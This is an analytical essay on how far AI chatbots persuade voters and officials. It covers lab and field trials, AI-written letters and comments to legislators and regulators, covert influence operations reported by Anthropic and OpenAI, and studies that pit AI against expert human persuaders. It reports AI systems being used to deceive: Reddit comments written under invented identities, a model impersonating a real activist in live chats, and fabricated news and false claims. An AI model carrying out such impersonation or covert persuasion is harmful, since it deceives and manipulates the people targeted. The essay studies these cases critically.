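The effect may also have faded. One survey experiment summarised in UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* found that security videos raised trust even when unverified claims of fraud followed them, but the gain was gone a week later. But the Houston campaign was still sending messages during the survey, so voters had not gone weeks without a reminder.

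The trial shows that a real message, tested on thousands of people across parties, can fail with the audience a campaign most wants to persuade. But because so much changed at once, we can't use it to estimate how much smaller effects generally are in the field than in the lab, or to conclude that every survey effect falls to zero.

*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* (Cao and Athey, 2024) reports a field experiment with 14,000 voters before the 2022 midterms. A message about both parties' role in overseeing elections raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured moderates felt less need to vote. So a message can change opinions outside a survey and still have an unwelcome effect on behaviour.

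### How often surveys and field trials agree

Comparisons of laboratory and field experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, tested the effects of newspaper coverage in a laboratory and in people's homes at the same time, and found stronger effects in the laboratory. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found more agreement. They reviewed pairs of laboratory and field experiments from across the social sciences and found a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both settings put the effects in exactly the same order. They cautioned that researchers choose which pairs to run and publish, which could make agreement look stronger than it is.

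The rank correlation can also be high when effects are much smaller outside the laboratory. If every effect shrank to a tenth of its size, the order would stay the same. Experiments may therefore be a better guide to which technique works best than to how much it will achieve. For chatbots, the finding that conversation persuades more than a written message would then deserve more weight than any forecast of votes.

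### Cheap content and scarce attention

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez argue that AI makes political content easier to produce but doesn't remove the obstacles that have always limited the effect of such content. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting change in public opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large scale. They think AI will mostly reinforce what people already read and do.

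They claim that AI's other effects will be larger than any from persuading voters. It makes monitoring and producing content easier for groups with few resources, and governments that control its development could build their preferred narratives into it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* makes a similar case from recent national elections, which generative AI did not upend as some had predicted. Its reasons include the difficulty of reaching people who have so much else to watch, and the many personal and social influences on a vote. The election results are weaker evidence than these reasons, because if campaigns made little use of persuasive chatbots, the results would not show what heavy use could do.

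The argument about attention also depends on what attention costs. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, which allowed for the difficulty of reaching people, persuading a voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it is modest given that the technology makes the text itself almost free.

### Whether conversation is an exception

Supporters of the chatbot experiments can fairly reply that much of this record concerns one-way messages such as letters, advertisements, postcards and reminders, while chatbots can answer objections. The same two researchers who found so little persuasion in general elections also found field evidence that a conversation can have lasting effects.

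In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla tested deep canvassing, the method of sympathetic listening and shared experience that Hackenburg and colleagues later tried with chatbots. Canvassers in South Florida talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and encouraged them to take a transgender person's point of view. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters heard opposing arguments.

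Kalla and Broockman then ran three larger field experiments on attitudes to transgender people and to immigrants without legal status, described in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020). In total, canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. The effects were small, but in the first experiment they lasted at least four months.

These trials show that the lack of effects in general elections doesn't extend to all persuasion. They don't show that conversation alone is enough to persuade people, because Working America's canvassers also held conversations. Both the method and the subject differed. Deep canvassing dealt with prejudice and policy, where the choices carried no party labels, while Working America asked people to choose between a Republican and a Democrat. The success of deep canvassing therefore supports predictions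 about ballot measures and issue campaigns more than predictions about presidential elections.

The difference in method is a bigger problem for the reply. One of the 2020 experiments compared two kinds of doorstep conversation about immigration. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but attitudes changed when canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, a method called deep canvassing. In surveys, by contrast, chatbots persuaded most when told to supply facts and less when told to use deep canvassing. The chatbots' persuasiveness therefore probably has a different source from the canvassers'.

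That contrast has two possible explanations. Facts may work in surveys because participants are paid to read them, in which case the chatbots' main strength would be the first to disappear in a campaign. Or canvassers' arguments may have failed because a person at the door can remember only a few points, while a model can produce a relevant fact for almost any objection. None of the field trials here used a chatbot, so they can't show which explanation is right.

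The surveys do suggest that chatbots are more than another form of advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which Kalla himself co-wrote, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders and could still detect the AI's effect five to ten months later, but not the humans'. An effect that lasts for months is harder to dismiss than one measured minutes after a chat, although everyone in the study had agreed to take part.

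## The case that the experiments miss lobbying and covert operations

Some people think AI could gain political influence in ways that matter more than changing voters' opinions. A lobbyist may need to convince only two members of a regulatory board, and a foreign government may only want a false story to spread until a minister has to deny it. Public opinion might not move in either case, so even a perfect experiment on ordinary voters would be a poor guide to the outcome. People who trust the chatbot experiments and people who doubt them both assume that AI's influence would come from changing voters' opinions, and they mostly disagree about how much of the measured effect would remain in a real campaign.

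This criticism of the experiments is fair, but it isn't evidence that AI has much influence by these other routes. That evidence has to come from research on officials, public consultations and covert operations, where researchers can rarely run controlled tests.

### How lobbying works

Lobbyists first need access to officials, who have little time and tend to give it to people they know, to large employers and to groups with members in their district. A chatbot can't persuade a legislator who never talks to it, however well it argues.

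Lobbyists also supply technical information. A legislator's staff may have a few days to understand a complicated bill, and a trade association can give them cost estimates, legal analysis and the text of an amendment. Some of this help goes to officials who already agree with the lobbyist but lack the time or staff to act. The help lets them act without changing their opinions, so a 0–100 opinion scale would record no effect. AI could make such work much cheaper for both small charities and oil companies.

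An average shift among panel members doesn't measure access, technical help or the pressure that lobbyists create with letters, calls and comments. If a chatbot moved a board of 12 people by an average of 4 points, the decision might not change, because it depends on the one or two members in the middle. Officials should also be harder to move than panel members because they know the subject. But they depend on outsiders for technical facts, and facts were the chatbots' most effective tool in the British experiments.

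However, those facts were often wrong. An official who repeats a lobbyist's false figure in public may refuse to deal with that lobbyist again. The experiments don't capture this risk, because participants never have to deal with the chatbot again.

There is no direct evidence on whether AI can change an official's mind. The chatbot experiments recruited members of the public, and the best-known experiment on legislators did not measure whether they changed their minds.

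### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment to test whether American state legislators would treat letters written by GPT-3 like letters from constituents. They summarise it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. OpenAI released GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT.

Undergraduates wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters about gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave GPT-3 one letter from each side on each issue, 12 in all, and had it write more. They then emailed more than 7,000 legislators about 32,000 letters, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

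The outcome was whether the legislator's office replied. If staff had spotted the AI letters, they would presumably have ignored more of them. Reply rates differed by only about 2 percentage points overall, and on three of the six issues they didn't differ. So a model that is now very old could pass for a constituent almost as well as a student could. Current models write far better, though offices may have become more suspicious since 2020.

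A reply is weak evidence of influence. A staff member can send one without the legislator reading the letter, and Kreps and Kriner didn't measure votes or changes of position. They also compared AI letters only with human letters, so we can't tell whether either kind had more effect than no letter. Each legislator received four or five emails on average, so the experiment didn't test what happens when thousands arrive.

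Kreps filled part of this gap by citing, in The Hill's *Lawmakers struggle to recognize AI-generated emails, study finds*, studies showing that letters influence which issues legislators take up. If AI letters pass as real ones, they should have the same influence. That is plausible while AI letters are rare, but once offices know that anyone can mass-produce them, they may start to discount all letters, including those from real constituents.

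### Comments sent to regulators

Two recent disputes in California show what this could look like. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged households to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. The board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. An agency spokesperson called this "an unusually high number", according to the article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*.

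Public records showed that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. But it's unclear whether AI wrote any of them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Canary Media (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*) that the firm hadn't used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

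The other dispute concerns air quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026), which gives the side of the campaign's opponents, says an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition used a platform named Speak4 to send regulators emails. Canary Media reports that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had never sent anything. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but nobody has established how these emails came about. Putting someone's name on an email without permission doesn't require AI.

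In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, delivered the officials' letter and is a party to the dispute, so its description of the comments as AI-generated is an allegation.

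The Southern California vote shows why an experiment on voters could miss this kind of influence. If two of the seven opponents had switched, the rules would have passed. The 20,000 emails amounted to about one for every 850 of the more than 17 million people whose air the agency regulates. A campaign could generate that many without changing public opinion, but they could easily look like a public revolt to a board member.

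Nobody has shown that the emails changed a vote. Some members may have opposed the rules from the start, or listened to industry representatives they met in person, and the flood of emails may only have given them a convenient justification. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary what officials see, and neither agencies nor lobbyists have much reason to let them.

AI can also inflate apparent opposition when the objectors are real. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets people register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. Officials have traditionally taken a letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it, but a letter that takes no effort to send is a much weaker sign.

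### Covert operations that used Claude

The best recent evidence on influence operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a representative sample.

Anthropic rates reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean that it spread to more platforms and wider audiences.

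| Operators, according to Anthropic | Claude's main role | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, news stories, staff management | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Software for a network of fake accounts in Malaysia, false dossiers | 2 |
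| People producing content for Russian state media | Writing, translating and editing news | not given |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in several languages | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh who supported the Awami League party | Fabricated news stories for videos | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, articles, profiles of individuals | 2 |
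| One operator in Kenya | Posts imitating grassroots support for the government | 1 |
| One person working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, draft UN testimony, files on politicians and critics | 3 |

Most of the content drew little or no engagement. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have responded to them. In the Central African Republic, a single account produced material for a radio station that the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded. This material went out every day on FM radio and in local news outlets. Anthropic found that the largest real audiences came through state media, which already had listeners before anyone used AI.

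Covert operators often used Claude for more than writing propaganda. The radio operation used it for employment contracts, job descriptions and scoring staff. The Iranian institutions used it for plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. Such support work may be AI's main benefit to covert operators, and persuasion experiments can't measure it.

The operation linked to the United Arab Emirates came closest to lobbying. Its operator researched 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, as if they were independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic's summary describes testimony delivered in a live session, but in the detailed case the company says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience. There is no evidence that a diplomat or legislator changed position.

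The MEK-linked operation most resembled the chatbot experiments. Its operators had Claude imitate a real activist, using thousands of his posts as a guide, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise AI was involved. The operation received only a Category Two rating, but a message that seems to come from a friend could be far more persuasive than one from a stranger. Anthropic has no evidence on whether these conversations changed anyone's mind.

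### False fronts in Latin America and the Western press

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that reached further. OpenAI rated one of them Category Five, its first rating that high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

The Category Five operation was Russian and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, and hired locals, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing whom they worked for. The group also spread fake audio clips. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one from Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

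The Russians said that in another hoax they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news report about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

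A survey of ordinary Peruvians or Poles would probably have shown no effect from any of this, which supports the third view. But the case is weak evidence about AI. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated material made up only a minority of their work. Locals who thought they had ordinary jobs did much of the research. The politician may also have disliked Bandera's admirers long before the hoax.

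The operators' claims need particular caution because the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything in the operators' reports.

The other operation, an Iranian one that OpenAI rated Category Four, relied more on AI for persuasion. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran, then to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KIOS that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago.

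Publication doesn't show that the articles persuaded readers. Johnson reports that many of them drew few comments or reactions, and the outlets were small to medium-sized. One persona posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without prior staff review.

The Iranian group also used ChatGPT to write social media comments about the war. These typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the group's own accounts. The articles did better because they appeared in established outlets that already had readers.

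An earlier Russian campaign, run by the pro-Kremlin network Rybar, shows this dependence on distribution even more clearly. According to Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign*, an operator generated seven posts from one prompt, and six accounts on X published them. Views per post ranged from 57 to more than 150,000, and followers per account from 827 to more than 600,000. Account size probably explains most of the gap in views, though the wording of each post may have mattered a little.

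OpenAI's other reports from 2026 describe smaller audiences. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two operations that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs. Both gained little or no authentic engagement, according to CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection*.

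In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a fake Israeli research institute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work. Individual posts got few views, but OpenAI still considered the operation significant because of the infrastructure it had built.

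### What volume and reach can show

In the peer-reviewed paper *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it began to use generative AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

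So the outlet could produce more propaganda without making it less convincing. But the survey showed articles to people who had agreed to read them, so it couldn't measure the effect on the site's real readers. The before-and-after comparison also can't rule out other causes, such as a larger budget or busier news.

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found a similar increase in the speed and scale of influence campaigns, although researchers had expected AI to make them more sophisticated as well. Experiments on short political messages also suggest that AI mainly saves labour. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports that Robb Willer of Stanford University and his colleagues found AI-written policy messages about as persuasive as human-written ones, with small effects in both cases. Publishing twice as many articles doesn't double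 the number of people who read them or the number who change their minds.

Willer worries about volume for a different reason. The messages had their strongest effects on people who already agreed with them, so a large amount of AI content could deepen existing divisions even if it converted nobody.

Reach is a better measure than volume, but it doesn't measure belief. An official denial shows that a government thought a rumour was worth answering, but people may have heard the rumour without believing it. A high category doesn't guarantee a large audience either. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence that they reached people beyond the accounts that posted them.

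Low measured reach doesn't prove that an operation failed, either. Files on 18 legislators need very few readers to be useful, and private conversations produce no likes or shares to count. Anthropic also can't see what happens to content once it leaves Claude, and it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Neither company can investigate operations that it hasn't noticed or that use another developer's models, and those may include the most successful ones.

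Some operations also take time to find an audience. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that operators struggled most with distribution and that AI didn't solve this. But he warned against complacency, because operations that have failed for a long time can suddenly reach a wide audience.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. It is also unclear whether AI makes lobbying more effective. The third view is right that experiments on voters can't settle these questions, but its supporters have mostly shown that people are trying to use AI in these ways.

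### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

One experiment did test AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they award its author a public "delta".

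The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments were based only on the post. Personalised comments also used guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

In their draft paper, the researchers reported that about 18% of the personalised comments and 17% of the generic ones earned a delta, compared with 9% for the specially trained model and about 3% for human commenters. The small difference between personalised and generic comments is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personalisation adds little.

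The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and the reaction was furious. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The AI's comments also included invented personal histories, with different comments written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some people who replied may have shared painful experiences of their own.

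The researchers argued that the public needed to know how well such manipulation could work, and said they had checked every comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish the paper, so the results never went through peer review.

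The experiment avoided several weaknesses of paid surveys. Participants were using the site for their own reasons, and the AI comments competed with comments from other people. Awarding a delta is also public, so it takes slightly more commitment than moving a slider in a private questionnaire.

But people who post on r/changemyview have asked for counterarguments, which makes them unusually open to persuasion. They can award a delta for a small change of view, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The comparison with humans wasn't randomised, because human commenters chose which posts to answer. Many of them probably wrote only a line or two, while the AI wrote a full argument every time. The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people is therefore much less reliable than the comparison between the three AI versions.

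The experiment also can't show whether secrecy helped, because no comments carried an AI label. Some evidence suggests it might not have. In experiments that Walsh describes, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their own views and told some of them that AI had written the text. Those people were more open to the arguments than people who thought a human had written the same words, partly because they assumed that AI had no wish to persuade them. A false claim to be a rape survivor might still have won more trust than an AI label, but the Zurich researchers didn't test the false identities separately from the arguments.

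## Whether the human persuaders were a fair comparison

The Zurich team compared its AI only with unpaid Reddit commenters. A campaign can hire canvassers, consultants and advertising firms, so it learns little from a study in which AI beats untrained members of the public.

The first studies that compared AI with humans in conversation were fairly criticized for their choice of human persuaders. That criticism became much weaker in 2026, when researchers tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers and AI was still more persuasive. But those tests took place in a chat window, which suits AI, and many kinds of political professional have never been tested against AI in this way.

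### Debates and quizzes with online workers

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran short online debates with 900 participants. Each person debated either OpenAI's GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The software assigned sides at random, so people often had to defend a position they didn't hold. They had four minutes to write an opening argument and three minutes each for a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

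GPT-4 clearly beat the human opponents only when it had these personal details. With them, it raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with human opponents who had no details. Leaving aside ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error.

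The human opponents in this study were easy to beat because they were ordinary participants with a few minutes to think about a randomly assigned side. GPT-4 had a handicap too, because the researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the humans wrote more than it did.

People with nothing to gain may also not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for success. (Some papers cite this study under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) The team recruited 1,242 people through Prolific. Some took a ten-question quiz and were rewarded for correct answers, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one.

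Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 10 points when the persuaders argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when they argued for right ones. Claude's influence faded over the course of the quiz, but the humans' didn't.

Payment probably made the human persuaders try harder, but they still weren't professionals. The task was also very different from political persuasion. Someone unsure about a trivia question has little reason to resist a confident suggestion, whereas a voter may have held an opinion on immigration for years.

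*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of them, close to a draw, and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Independent raters gave it higher marks than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness and evidence. Those marks measure how well it debated in front of an audience, which isn't quite the same as changing the mind of the person it is talking to.

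### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2026 study of expert persuaders to answer this objection. Three of its four experiments measured opinions, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. The team used the standard design, with ten positions on British policy and typed conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. The team did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the team instructed them all to rely on facts and evidence.

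| Human persuaders | Number | Basic pay per hour | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

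These are shifts on the 0–100 opinion scale, relative to the control group. AI's own average effect was about 13 points.

The gap was largest between the AI and the ordinary online workers, the same easy comparison that the earlier studies made. The tournament winners came from an earlier three-week contest, in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations over four elimination rounds. The team invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI, and these winners were about one and a half times as persuasive as the unselected workers.

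All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. On average, they had nearly nine years of competitive experience. They chose the ten issues themselves by voting for the ones they expected to argue best. The four most persuasive debaters won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and every debater earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8.50, based on how their effect compared with AI's.

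The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did about as well as the tournament winners and somewhat worse than the debaters. That may be partly because they had to argue about policies the debaters had picked. But AI also won by a wide margin in the fourth experiment, where canvassers had to raise money for a charity their firm had worked for.

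Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, in case a few people were much better than the average. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a debater, was 4 points below AI's average. This analysis might miss a rare person who could match AI, because each persuader held only a limited number of conversations and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average. However, an analysis without that adjustment found no more high scorers than chance would produce.

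The humans' choice of style does not explain AI's lead either. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of human persuaders.

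### What coaching and a speed limit changed

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions training against the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

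After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. The 6.0 figure is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it uses only AI's results from the first experiment.

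In the same experiment, the team also tested an AI limited to about the same speed and reply length as a debater. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limited AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The full-speed AI beat the limited version by 4.2 points.

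So the advantage seems to come from how much text AI can deliver rather than from better judgement about what to write. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for full-speed AI and under 300 for a coached debater. The earlier GPT-4 debates fit this explanation, because the model wrote less than its opponents and did no better than untrained people when given no personal details.

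Hackenburg and colleagues think the checkable claims are the important part of all this text. Full-speed AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed version about 12. When the AI was slowed down, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

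False claims seem to work about as well as true ones. Participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This makes the contest slightly unfair to professionals, who would risk their reputations by making false claims. But AI's lead didn't depend on making more false claims than people did. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

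But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the results. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, so they went from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims well or because something else in their messages helped.

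As in the earlier British experiments, the team didn't randomise the number of claims, and it can't yet explain why more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person, or the length alone may make the case look strong.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports results from the United States. Researchers gave some chatbots the instructions that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, which were to use information, and told others simply to persuade. Overall, the information instructions made no difference. They seemed to help Claude and Grok, but they cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people supporting its side from about 20 percentage points to 11.

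In an exploratory analysis of 4,790 of these conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was unrelated to persuasion, while suggestions to take action, such as calling a representative, were strongly related to it. The analysis rated how prominent evidence was and didn't count claims, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Chatbots without special instructions also wrote a lot. Still, adding statistics doesn't always make a model more persuasive. The experiment with slowed AI is better evidence than either set of correlations, because the team assigned the speed limit at random.

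### How much depends on the chat window

The result with slowed AI matters for real campaigns because many channels leave no room for 294-word replies. A voter may put up with a message that long in a website chat, but probably not in a text message or a social media reply. If a channel keeps messages short, AI may lose most of its lead over a very good human persuader.

The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. If only length matters, AI would keep its advantage even in a slow exchange of long emails, but if speed matters too, it would lose some of that advantage wherever people reply hours after reading a message.

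AI would still be effective without its lead over coached champions. The slowed AI shifted opinions by roughly 10 points relative to the control group, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for the ordinary online workers. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that even with short messages, AI could persuade better than most of the people a campaign is likely to have.

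Some of the study's rules probably made the humans perform worse than they would at work. The software blocked copying and pasting, to stop anyone from using AI-written text, and humans couldn't begin typing until their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer texting voters could paste a full paragraph with sources from a file of prepared answers within seconds. If AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides, such a file could remove much of that advantage. No experiment has tested this, although Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down.

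Speech would narrow AI's speed advantage, because people talk much faster than they type and a voice model speaking at a natural pace can't deliver 300 words in a second. The text format was also unfamiliar to the canvassers and removed their voice and manner, while AI kept all its usual strengths. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Face-to-face contact may still help humans more than these studies suggest, but nobody has run the same contest in person.

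The participants were also strangers to their persuaders. A campaign that asks supporters to text their own friends benefits from a trust that none of the human persuaders had. An AI model could help write those texts, but recipients would still trust them because they came from a friend.

Finally, the AI and human persuaders both had a paid audience, but payment probably helps whoever sends the longest messages, because unpaid people are more likely to skip a long paragraph than a short one. Without payment, part of AI's lead over humans could therefore disappear, even among voters who agree to chat.

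### Advertisements and consultants' messages

Most voters never have a long conversation with a canvasser, so a campaign may care more about how a chatbot compares with an advertisement. An advertisement is also in some ways a harder test for a chatbot than an improvised conversation, because professionals have had time to write, film and edit it.

Chen and colleagues found no advantage for AI in their 2025 experiments. The first compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher talking about students without legal immigration status. The team chose the video because it had worked very well in earlier research, and it changed opinions about as much as the chatbot did. In the second, 5,267 people either saw a campaign advertisement or talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The advertisements and conversations raised the share of people supporting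 the position by about the same amount, though the advertisements did slightly better when opinions were measured on a five-point scale.

Newer chatbots did better when three of the same researchers tested them for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On immigration, chatbots raised the share supporting lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. All four models in that comparison beat the advertisement, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

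That was the only issue on which the team randomly assigned people to a chatbot or an advertisement. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. By that estimate, the advertisement had an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment, which tested later models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had no advertisement. The claim that AI now beats advertising is therefore well supported for one policy and more tentative for others.

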